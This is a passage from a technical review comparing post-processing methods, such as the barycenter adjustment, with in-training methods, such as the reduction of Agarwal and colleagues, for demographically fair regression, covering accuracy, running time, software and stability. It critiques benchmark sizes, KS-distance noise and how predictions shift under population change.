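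The two approaches differed most with linear regression on NLSY. The base model had an MSE of 0.153 and a KS distance of 0.73. An in-training method by Oneto, Donini and Pontil raised the error only to 0.156 but left a KS distance of 0.50, which is too large for anyone who needs approximate parity. Post-processing reduced the distance to 0.09 and raised the error to 0.203. With kernel regression on the same data, Oneto and colleagues' method reached a KS distance of 0.06 at an MSE of 0.066, and post-processing reached 0.03 at 0.081. The in-training method therefore looks quite competitive with kernel regression, though inadequate with linear regression.

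In some comparisons, one method was both fairer and more accurate. On Student Performance, post-processing beat a fair random forest by Raff, Sylvester and Mills, which accounts for fairness as it grows its trees, on both measures. The reduction also beat that forest on both measures on four of the five datasets. These results show that in-training methods differ a good deal, so beating one of them does not show that a method is better than in-training methods in general.

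The choice of base model often mattered more than the choice of fairness method. On the crime data, a post-processed random forest and a linear regression with no fairness adjustment both had an MSE of 0.033, but the KS distance was 0.08 for the random forest and 0.55 for the linear regression. On Law School, kernel regression had an MSE of 0.040 and linear regression had 0.107, a wider gap than the one between any two fairness methods applied to the same base model.

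### A comparison without group membership

Unlike many in-training methods, the barycenter method needs the sensitive attribute to make predictions. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* removes this difference by comparing a group-blind post-processor with Agarwal and colleagues' reduction method.

The experiments used the Communities and Crime dataset and a sample of 2,000 students from the Law School dataset. Each random split used 40% of the cases for training, 40% for calibration without outcomes and 20% for testing. The base model was a linear regression, and a logistic regression estimated each person's group. Taturyan and colleagues trained the reduction in two ways, once on the same 40% of labeled cases and once with outcomes for the calibration cases as well, which gave it twice as many known outcomes as the post-processor.

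They repeated everything ten times at five levels of slack, from 1/2 down to 1/65,536, and describe their method as competitive with the reduction or better in both settings. They report the results only in plots, with no table of errors and KS distances. The levels of slack are also far apart. If the base models on Law School were about as unfair as those of Chzhen and colleagues, a slack of 1/2 or 1/4 would not have constrained the reduction at all. The two smallest levels are far too small to measure with 400 test cases.

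Still, this is the most closely matched comparison of the two approaches in regression, since neither predictor sees the group and both produce several points on a frontier. The results give no sign that post-processing loses accuracy because it starts from a finished model. But a linear base model with a dozen or a hundred features is unlikely to leave out information that a fair predictor would need. The failures that Woodworth and colleagues describe would be more likely with a base model that can use only a few of its inputs.

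In an additional experiment on Adult, Taturyan and colleagues predicted age instead of income, with sex as the sensitive attribute, again using a sample of 2,000. There is no obvious reason why predicted ages should satisfy demographic parity. The choice shows how few public datasets have a numeric target, a sensitive attribute and a plausible reason to want parity.

### Newer methods and their rivals

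Zuo and colleagues compared their method, which edits the weights of a neural network, with the barycenter method and the private method of Xian and colleagues. All three are post-processing methods, so the results say nothing about in-training. The two rivals also had to work with guessed group membership. The figures are averages over 50 random splits:

| Method | Law School MSE | Law School KS | COMPAS MSE | COMPAS KS |
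| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base network | 0.055 | 0.376 | 0.185 | 0.256 |
| Barycenter method | 0.061 | 0.267 | 0.403 | 0.271 |
| Xian and colleagues | 0.062 | 0.258 | 0.227 | 0.156 |
| Edited weights | 0.088 | 0.235 | 0.214 | 0.130 |

On Law School, the older barycenter method was more accurate than Zuo and colleagues' method at equal fairness, even with guessed groups. One of the weaker settings they tried for their own method gave the same KS distance as the barycenter method, 0.267, but its MSE was 0.070, against 0.061 for the barycenter method. Zuo and colleagues nevertheless call the trade-offs on this dataset similar.

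On COMPAS, editing the weights beat both other methods on both measures. However, the barycenter method's MSE of 0.403 is too high to be explained by the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The outcome is 0 or 1, so predicting 0.5 for everyone would give an MSE of 0.25 and perfect parity. Something probably went wrong with this baseline, so beating it is weak evidence in favor of editing the weights. The comparison with Xian and colleagues' method is more informative, although that method was also designed for known groups.

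Feng and colleagues also compared their method only with post-processing. In their quantile experiment on the crime data, the only other fair method was that of Liu and colleagues. A second experiment used the Health and Retirement Survey, a long-running University of Michigan study of aging. They used 26 characteristics of 12,766 people, such as age, net worth and years of education, to predict how many daily activities each person needs help with. The sensitive attribute was whether the person was married or had a partner.

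For this task, Feng and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary Poisson regression. Their method reduced the KS distance on a larger dataset from health research, but the experiment can't show whether another fair method would have done so with less loss of accuracy. They criticize the reduction method because its grid adds approximation error and requires extra tuning, but they did not run it.

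Their rule for choosing settings was nearly the reverse of the one Chzhen and colleagues used. For the smooth version of their curve, they kept the settings with the lowest 10% of KS distances and then picked the one with the smallest prediction loss. The two rules could produce quite different results for the same method and data.

Franks and Miroshnikov, whose method is meant for lenders, also chose two post-processing methods to compare with theirs. One rescales the inputs of a trained model and searches for the best scaling. The other is a version of the optimal-transport approach that produces explainable predictions and no longer depends on the group. They set in-training methods aside largely because tracing a frontier by retraining can require a prohibitive amount of computation on large datasets.

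### Post-processing with an in-training penalty

In the FRAPPÉ experiments, Ţifrea and colleagues isolate the effect of applying a fairness penalty during or after training better than most. They take an in-training method, apply its penalty to a correction added to a finished model, and compare the trade-off frontiers of the two approaches. Because the penalty is the same, any difference in results must come from when and how it is applied.

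The experiments covered several in-training methods on Adult, COMPAS and two education datasets, with results averaged over ten runs. The frontiers were similar throughout, even when the base model was a three-layer neural network and the correction was only linear, so a simple correction was enough to match full retraining. Almost all of these tasks were classification, though. The experiment on Communities and Crime used a continuous sensitive attribute, but its criterion was equalised odds, and the results varied widely because the penalty is hard to optimize.

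The post-processing version did better when few people had group labels. On the Adult dataset, with group labels for only a small part of the training data, the in-training version struggled to beat a crude baseline that keeps each prediction with some probability and otherwise assigns the favorable outcome. The post-processing version reached the same fairness with low error. Ţifrea and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. That explanation doesn't depend on the outcome being yes or no, so something similar could well happen in regression, but these experiments don't test regression.

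### A larger study in classification

Researchers have tested fairness methods for classification on a much larger scale. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Cruz and Hardt evaluated thousands of models on tabular data and found that no pre-processing or in-training method achieved a better trade-off than a simple form of post-processing, which takes the best available classifier and gives each group its own cutoff.

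Earlier papers had often reported the opposite. Cruz and Hardt fault some of these comparisons for using methods built on different base models, and some for comparing models that satisfied the fairness criterion to different degrees. The crime data give an example of the first problem. A post-processed random forest had an MSE of 0.033 and a KS distance of 0.08, both lower than the 0.037 and 0.14 for the in-training method of Oneto and colleagues with linear regression. But random forests predict these crime rates better than linear models do with or without fairness, so the comparison mostly reflects the choice of base model.

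Their solution, which they call unprocessing, is roughly post-processing in reverse. It takes a model that some method has made fair and chooses new cutoffs without the fairness constraint, to show how accurate the underlying model would be without it. Researchers can then compare methods from a common starting point and at the same degree of fairness.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) reports that choosing cutoffs by group gives the best possible trade-off if the classifier is already among the best available, and that Cruz and Hardt found this held in practice for most such classifiers. This agrees with the theory for regression, where adjusting an ideal base model by group is also optimal under squared error.

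There are several reasons to be careful about applying the result to regression:

- A classifier's post-processing starts from a score and ends with a yes or no, so it needs to match only one or two rates per group. Under demographic parity, regression has to match whole distributions.
- Cutoffs by group require the group of everyone who receives a decision. Many in-training methods do not, so part of the advantage may come from this extra information.
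- Classification benchmarks can be very large. The five census datasets in *ABCFair* have between 620,937 and 3.2 million cases, against 1,994 in Communities and Crime. With so much data a base model can come close to ideal, which is the condition under which post-processing should do best.
- Accuracy in classification counts wrong decisions. It does not register how far a score has moved as long as it stays on the same side of the cutoff, while squared error penalizes every change.

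The second of these applies less to a bank or employer that is legally allowed to use group membership. If such an organization also has plenty of data, the classification results are fairly good evidence for its case, but they are much weaker evidence for a group-blind regression model trained on 2,000 cases.

### Running time

The clearest advantage of post-processing in these experiments is speed. Taturyan and colleagues measured the average time to train one model at one level of slack, on a laptop:

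| Dataset | Post-processing | Reduction, same labeled data | Reduction, twice the labeled data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communities and Crime | 5.9 s | 199 s | 378 s |
| Law School sample | 0.8 s | 136 s | 241 s |
| Adult sample | 3.7 s | 97 s | 175 s |

With the same labeled data, the reduction took between 26 and 175 times as long as post-processing. The experiments with the reduction ran for 13.5 hours in total and produced 200 models (two datasets, two training settings, five levels of slack and ten repetitions), at about four minutes each. Four minutes is not a problem for someone who needs one fair model from 2,000 cases. The running time would matter with a million cases, or with a base model that takes hours to train, because the reduction trains a new model in every round.

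The time the reduction takes also varies widely. On the crime data with twice the labeled data, it averaged 378 seconds with a standard deviation of 264 seconds, while the standard deviation for post-processing was half a second. The number of rounds the reduction needs is hard to predict.

The difference in running time was smaller in FRAPPÉ, because both versions used the same penalty and the post-processing times included training the base model. With one penalty aimed at demographic parity, computing the trade-off frontier on the Adult dataset took 113 minutes with in-training and 15 minutes with post-processing. Post-processing reused one base model per dataset for every setting, so changing the fairness criterion or the sensitive attribute later would require fitting only a new correction.

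The barycenter method should be even faster, because it only has to sort predictions after the base model is trained. The resources it needs depend on whether calibration data are available, as they were in all the comparisons above.

### What the software offers

Software for fair machine learning is mostly built for classification. Defrance and colleagues took the ten methods in their benchmark from six packages, and they note that standard libraries such as Fairlearn, a popular Python package, are designed for yes/no decisions. Taturyan and colleagues reported in 2024 that Fairlearn did not support demographic parity for regression. They found hardly any other open-source method for the group-blind case and had to ask Agarwal and colleagues for their code. Chzhen and colleagues had also relied on a prototype from Agarwal and colleagues in 2020.

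Fairlearn does support the other algorithm from the same paper, which enforces bounded group loss in regression. Scutari's R package fairml includes in-training methods for linear models, such as the ridge penalty on the sensitive attribute. For post-processing, the Python package EquiPy implements the barycenter method and can handle several sensitive attributes in turn. Taturyan et al., Zuo et al. and Ţifrea et al. have published code for their experiments, but research code often receives little maintenance.

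The lack of packages probably hinders in-training methods more than post-processing. A programmer can write the barycenter method in a few dozen lines with a sorting function and test it on a small example. The reduction needs a loop that updates the weights on the fairness constraints, a learner that accepts new targets, and a stopping rule. A mistake in any of these may go unnoticed because the result is still a plausible model.

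### Who tests what, and on how much data

Every regression comparison described here appeared in a paper that proposed a new method, and each of those methods was a form of post-processing:

| Study | In-training rivals | Post-processing rivals | Regression tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chzhen and colleagues | 5 | 0 | 5 datasets |
| Taturyan and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 3 datasets |
| Zuo and colleagues | 0 | 2 | Law School, and COMPAS with a yes/no outcome |
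| Feng and colleagues | 0 | 1 | Quantiles of crime rates, and counts of daily activities |

Researchers know their own method best and have the most reason to tune it well. Even when they act in good faith, they can end up testing rival methods with default settings, guessed group memberships or a prototype implementation. Comparisons by the inventors of in-training methods would presumably favor those methods instead.

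The test sets are also small for measuring a KS distance. Because this distance is the largest of many gaps, it is above zero on a finite test set even if parity holds exactly. For predictions without ties, the average value under exact parity is about

0.87 × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of test cases in the two groups. Repeating the experiment and averaging does not bring it down, since the distance is never negative.

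A test set from the crime data has about 300 communities in each group, for which the formula gives a distance of 0.07 from chance alone. The post-processed random forest's distance of 0.08 is therefore about as close to parity as the experiment could detect. In Taturyan and colleagues' Law School experiment, a test set had 400 students, of whom perhaps 64 were not white. Chance alone would then produce a distance of roughly 0.1. The base models in Chzhen and colleagues' Law School experiments were about that unfair, so a test set of this size is barely enough to distinguish a fair model from an unfair one.

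For Student Performance, the formula gives a distance of about 0.12 because a test set has only 195 pupils, but Chzhen and colleagues report 0.02 for post-processing and 0.07 for the reduction. A model that predicts only a few different values can fall below the formula, which may explain the reduction's figure but is unlikely to explain the one for post-processing. Calibrating on the test cases would produce distances this low, and the post-processing method allows it because it needs no outcomes, but then the distance on the crime data should also have been lower. Whatever the reason, the 71% improvement on this dataset is not a reliable estimate of the improvement for new pupils.

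All these studies measure error against the recorded outcomes. If past discrimination has distorted those outcomes, a model that corrects for it will look less accurate than it is. *ABCFair* includes a rare dataset that can separate this apparent loss of accuracy from a real one. It contains people's guesses about how 856 pupils would do at school, along with the pupils' actual results. The benchmark trains models on the guesses, which Defrance and colleagues assume to be far more biased than the results, and evaluates them on the results. A similar regression dataset, with both a biased and a more trustworthy salary or grade for each person, would show how much of the added MSE in these comparisons is a real loss of accuracy.

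## How stable are the results of each approach?

A model that comes close to parity in testing may not stay close to it. New applicants may differ from the sample used to fit the model, a second training run may produce a different model, and the population may change over the years. Individual predictions can also depend on chance even when the model treats groups consistently. Post-processing has stronger guarantees for new samples than in-training methods do. There is little direct evidence on the other points because most stability experiments test classifiers rather than regression models.

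### From one sample to the next

The barycenter method estimates ranks from a finite sample, so it achieves parity among new people only approximately. Chzhen and colleagues proved that the expected KS distance between two groups is at most

6/√(N + 1)

where N is the number of people from the smaller group in the unlabeled sample.

| N | Proven limit | Typical distance if both groups have N people |
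| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The limit is a worst case because it holds for any population and any base model, however poor. With fewer than 35 people, it exceeds 1 and is uninformative. The last column applies the earlier formula for KS distances due to chance to the half of each group's sample that supplies the ranks, because only errors in the ranks can make the groups' distributions differ. This gives about 0.87 × √(4/N).

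The results are least stable for small groups. If a company has 100 people in group A and 100,000 in group B, the limit is still 0.60, and the typical distance falls only to 0.12. But because the method takes a separate sample from each group and estimates the groups' shares independently, the company could collect more cases from A alone, without knowing their outcomes.

Chzhen and colleagues also showed that these errors hardly favor either group on average. Averaged over all possible samples, the difference between the groups' shares below any cutoff is at most 2/(N + 2), or about 0.02 for 100 people, and it is zero if the two samples are equally large. A single calibration may still put either A or B ahead, and if a company calibrates once and keeps the result for years, that group stays ahead for as long.

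The proof behind the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues gives a similar figure. With two groups, 40 thresholds and 95% confidence, a violation in the population can exceed the one in the training data by about 6.2/√n, where n is the number of labeled people in the group, plus a term that grows with the model's complexity. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one limits an average and the other holds with high probability. The extra term matters more, because the barycenter method has only a few curves to learn, whatever the base model, whereas a flexible model can overfit a fairness constraint just as it can overfit outcomes. Agarwal and colleagues left tree ensembles out of their results on the small datasets because these models overfitted heavily.

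Wang and colleagues measured how well an adjustment carries over to new people, using census data on 2018 incomes in California. When they compared white with non-white adults and closed the gap completely on the calibration sample, the gap among new people fell by more than 90%. With white, Black and Asian adults as three groups, the largest gap fell by only 71%, from 0.279 to 0.082. The gaps are measured in the logarithm of income, so the remaining gap is roughly 8% of income. The calibration sample had 51,855 people, but each result comes from a single split of the data, so neither shows how much the remaining gap would vary between splits. The largest gap was always between Black and Asian adults, so an auditor who compared each group only with the white majority, about three quarters of the sample, would have missed it.

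### From one training run to the next

Training a neural network or a random forest involves random choices, such as the initial weights or the cases used for each tree. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained 45,079 models on 14 datasets for the Fair Fairness Benchmark (*FFB*), which compares in-training methods. They found that fairness varied much more between runs than accuracy did. For most methods, a larger penalty weight reliably gave a fairer model. Adversarial training was the exception. Its results were scattered and showed no consistent trade-off, and changing the weight did little to control them. A kernel penalty on dependence gave the best trade-offs.

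All these models were yes/no classifiers. Some of the instability is also unrelated to fairness methods. For ordinary models trained on bank marketing data, accuracy over ten runs was 91.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions was 10.9 points with a standard deviation of 4.3. One group makes up less than 3% of that dataset. On Adult, where the groups are men and women, the gap was 16.7 points with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Han and colleagues got more stable fairness by gradually shrinking the training steps and stopping only once they were very small.

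*Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) compares only in-training methods because of their high variance, and warns that researchers can use this variance to report better fairness than a method usually achieves. Testing one model more carefully does not solve the problem. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six versions of a speech model that differ only in the random seed. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the spread between runs was 2.7 times as wide as the margin of error calculated from a single run.

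There is less evidence for regression. Wang and colleagues ran a simulation with 2,000 cases and an adjustment meant to halve the gap between two groups. Their reported standard errors imply that the remaining gap varied by about 22% between repetitions and the MSE by about 8%. Each repetition used new data and a new random forest, so these figures combine both kinds of variation.

*Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) reports results for the reduction on the crime data at 12 levels of slack. In all three series of runs, the KS distance rose with every increase in slack, from between 0.06 and 0.08 at the tightest setting to 0.48 at the loosest. Changing the slack therefore moves the distance in a consistent direction, unlike changing the weight in adversarial training. The slack is less reliable as a limit on the distance, since a slack of 0.01 left a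 distance at least six times as large.

Runs with the same slack also differed. At a slack of 0.06 the three distances were 0.19, 0.20 and 0.23, but at the loosest setting they were identical. This is probably because the reduction draws a model at random for each prediction, and with almost no constraint it has only one to draw from.

No published experiment seems to have tested both post-processing and in-training methods for fair regression under many different seeds. The closest is the 2020 comparison by Chzhen and colleagues, which used 30 splits of the crime data. The KS distances of the reduction (in-training) and the barycenter method (post-processing) both had a standard deviation of 0.01.

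Theory gives some reason to expect steadier fairness from post-processing. The limit of 6/√(N + 1) applies to every base model, so a company can retrain with a new seed, recalibrate and keep the same guarantee. A neural network with a fairness penalty has no such guarantee, because training may end at a different solution each time. A linear model with a penalty on the mean gap avoids this variation when its convex objective has a single best solution, as it usually does, because training then finds that solution whatever the seed.

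### When a prediction depends on chance

The tiny random numbers in the barycenter method matter mainly when many people share a base prediction. In the example of a tree that predicts 30 (thousand) for 40% of group A, suppose these people occupy ranks 0.2 to 0.6 and group B's predictions at those ranks run from 37 to 47. If the groups are the same size, each of these people receives a fair salary chosen at random between 33.5 and 38.5. The method draws a new random number for each prediction, so repeating the prediction may give the same person a different salary. A company could avoid this by storing one random number per person.

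In the reduction, chance affects more people, and the possible predictions for one person can differ more. If two equally likely models predict 20 and 40 for the same person, a coin flip decides which prediction that person gets. Using a single model for everyone would make the predictions repeatable but could make them unfair, since one model may favor group A at some cutoff and the other may favor group B.

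With the smoothing that Taturyan and colleagues recommend for a sample of 10,000 people, their group-blind method would give two applicants with identical features predictions that differ by about 4 thousand on average, on a scale from 0 to 100 thousand. That difference shrinks as the sample grows, but the predictions of the reduction's models may continue to differ however much data there is.

A predictor can be arbitrary even if it always gives the same person the same answer. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, trained ten classifiers that differed only in the seed and then adjusted each one to make it fair. The original classifiers mostly agreed about individual students. The fair versions agreed about roughly half of the students, but for 20% the prediction was comparable to a coin flip. Overall accuracy and fairness were similar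 across the ten, so the usual measures did not reveal this disagreement.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. A classifier has a single best cutoff, but that cutoff violates the fairness requirement. Two other cutoffs, one on each side of it, are tied as the most accurate ones that satisfy the requirement. The decision for anyone who falls between those two depends on which one is chosen.

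Both in-training and post-processing methods can have this problem. On Brazilian exam data, disagreement between models rose sharply for about half of the people under an earlier version of Agarwal and colleagues' reduction, and also under a post-processing method that flips uncertain predictions. But another post-processing method, by the inventors of the barycenter method, produced models that agreed on 90% of people.

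Regression differs in that the barycenter method has only one solution for a given base model, which helps stability. But the method can magnify small differences between base models. Suppose group A's predictions are spread evenly between 28 and 32, and group B's between 30 and 60. Raising a prediction in A by 1 moves that person up a quarter of A's ranking, which corresponds to a rise of 7.5 in B's distribution. If the groups are the same size, the fair prediction rises by 4.25, the average of 1 and 7.5. Retraining the base model with another seed could easily change a prediction by 1.

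Long and colleagues recommend averaging several models. Averaging 17 fair models on one of their education datasets and 30 on the other brought the disagreement back to its original level. In regression, averaging suits post-processing better than in-training methods, because averaging models that each satisfy demographic parity can break parity. With post-processing, a company can average its base models first and then adjust the result once.

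### How far individual predictions move

Someone whose premium or salary changes when a company introduces a fair model may care little about the distributions. Ruf and Detyniecki compared predictions from ordinary models with those from the reduction for the same 1,000 cases. These are their results for linear regression on the crime data, where predictions run from 0 to 1:

| Slack | KS distance | Largest decrease | Largest increase | Average change |
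| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness method | 0.485 | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0.063 | 0.722 | 0.125 | −0.063 |
| 0.04 | 0.160 | 0.581 | 0.125 | −0.054 |
| 0.10 | 0.288 | 0.423 | 0.125 | −0.035 |
| 0.20 | 0.457 | 0.134 | 0.125 | −0.007 |
| 0.23 | 0.480 | 0.024 | 0.125 | 0.000 |

With the fairness constraint at its tightest, one community's predicted crime rate fell by 72% of the whole scale. The constraint must account for most of that drop, because the largest decrease almost vanishes as the constraint loosens. The largest increase hardly changes, so it probably has another cause, such as raising a negative prediction to zero.

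Large changes in predictions can have causes other than fairness. When the original model was a random forest, some predictions rose by 0.42 or fell by 0.28 even at the loosest slack, where the KS distance was almost as large as before. These changes come mainly from replacing the forest with the fair model, which was linear. Post-processing avoids this problem because it keeps the original model. The results on Adult are hard to interpret. At the tightest slack, the fair model had a KS distance of 0.47, compared with 0.14 for the original, which suggests a fault in the experiment.

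Ruf and Detyniecki argue that customers facing much higher premiums would leave, and that lower average premiums would reduce the insurer's revenue. They propose simple corrections, which the salary example can illustrate if its numbers are read as premiums. Group A originally pays 20, 30 and 40, and group B pays 30, 45 and 60. Under full parity, both groups would pay 25, 37.5 and 50.

- **No increases, by capping.** Nobody pays more than before. A stays at 20, 30 and 40 while B drops to 25, 37.5 and 50. Revenue falls by 10%, and the KS distance goes back up from 0 to 1/3.
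- **No increases, by shifting.** Every fair premium drops by the largest increase, which is 10. Both groups pay 15, 27.5 and 40. Parity survives, but revenue falls by 27%.
- **A limit on changes in either direction.** Halving every change keeps it to at most 5, and amounts to an equal mixture of the original and the fair predictions. Revenue is unchanged, but parity is only partial.

A further correction subtracts the average change from every prediction, which keeps total revenue constant. The barycenter method does not need this correction if it weights each group in proportion to its size. No correction can keep revenue constant without raising some premiums, unless it leaves every premium unchanged.

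With the barycenter method, a company can also calculate the largest change to a group's predictions in advance, by multiplying the largest gap between the two groups at any rank by the other group's share of the population. The size of the changes still differs between groups. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues with three groups and a tolerance of half the original gap, the root-mean-square change in predictions was 1.58 for the smallest group (a fifth of the population) and 0.54 for the largest (about half).

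Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes*, explicitly aim to keep changes to a model's predictions small. They point out that experts may have spent a long time checking a pricing model before its release, and that a fairness method that changes many predictions undoes that work. Their group-blind method multiplies a classifier's score by a factor that depends on the person's features, with a penalty for factors far from 1. On Law School and COMPAS, it changed fewer decisions than four other methods, including adversarial training, at similar levels of accuracy and fairness.

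A count of changed decisions is less useful in regression, where the barycenter method usually changes almost everyone's prediction at least a little.

### When the population or the base model changes

An adjustment fits the population that it was calibrated on. Suppose A's base predictions run evenly from 20 to 40 and B's from 30 to 60, with equal groups. The barycenter method then multiplies every prediction in A by 1.25 and every prediction in B by 5/6, so both groups run from 25 to 50. What happens later depends on what changes:

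- If A's predictions rise by 2 because its members become better qualified, the old adjustment gives a KS distance of 0.1.
- If all predictions rise by 10%, parity survives. But the adjustment can't return more than 50, so the top 18% of each group all receive 50.
- If A shrinks to a fifth of the population, parity also survives, but the old weights are no longer the most accurate ones.
- If employers start to pay more for a skill, the predictions stay equally distributed but become less accurate. The adjustment cannot correct this, because it never uses outcomes.

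A model trained with a fairness constraint has the same weakness, since its constraint also refers to the old population. There is no general reason for one kind of method to lose parity faster than the other, and no published study seems to have followed fair regression models of both kinds through such a change. *FairSAM* (2025), a paper on image classification, summarizes earlier work showing that models that are fair in the laboratory can become biased in use. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) develops fairness audits that allow for shifts in the data, and defines demographic parity for classifiers. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) adapts post-processing to populations where outcomes have become more or less common in particular groups. It assumes access to the sensitive attribute.

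The methods differ more clearly in how much computation it takes to repair them. To refit the barycenter method, a company runs the base model on recent cases and sorts the predictions. Sorting a million numbers takes about 20 million comparisons, or roughly a second on an ordinary computer. To refit the reduction, the company has to retrain a series of models, which took minutes even with about 2,000 cases.

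Waiting for outcomes can delay retraining longer than the computation does. A law school that predicts first-year grades can recalibrate as soon as this year's applications arrive, but to retrain on the same students it has to wait more than a year for their grades. FRAPPÉ's correction for demographic parity can also be refitted before outcomes arrive, although fitting it takes more computation than sorting. The method of Feng and colleagues can't be refitted until the outcomes are available.

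The company also has to recalibrate when it replaces the base model, even if the population is the same. A person's rank in the old model's lists of predictions means little once the new model predicts on a different scale. With post-processing, the company can recalibrate by running the new model on the old calibration sample, whereas an in-training method requires it to impose the constraint again whenever it trains a new version.

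Frequent refitting also has drawbacks. If a company recalibrates every month on 100 new applicants from each group, the typical KS distance from sampling error alone is 0.17. Pooling a year of applicants reduces it to 0.05 but delays the response to a change in the population. Monthly refitting also makes individual results less consistent. In the example with fair salaries from 25 to 50, two identical applicants in the middle of the range who applied a month apart would receive salaries that differ by about 2.5 thousand on average, even if the population had not changed.

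Monitoring has the same limit. A company can compute the KS distance among recent applicants without knowing their outcomes, but with 100 people in each group, chance alone produces a distance of about 0.12. A real shift of 0.1, like the one in the first case above, would be hard to recognize in a single month's data.
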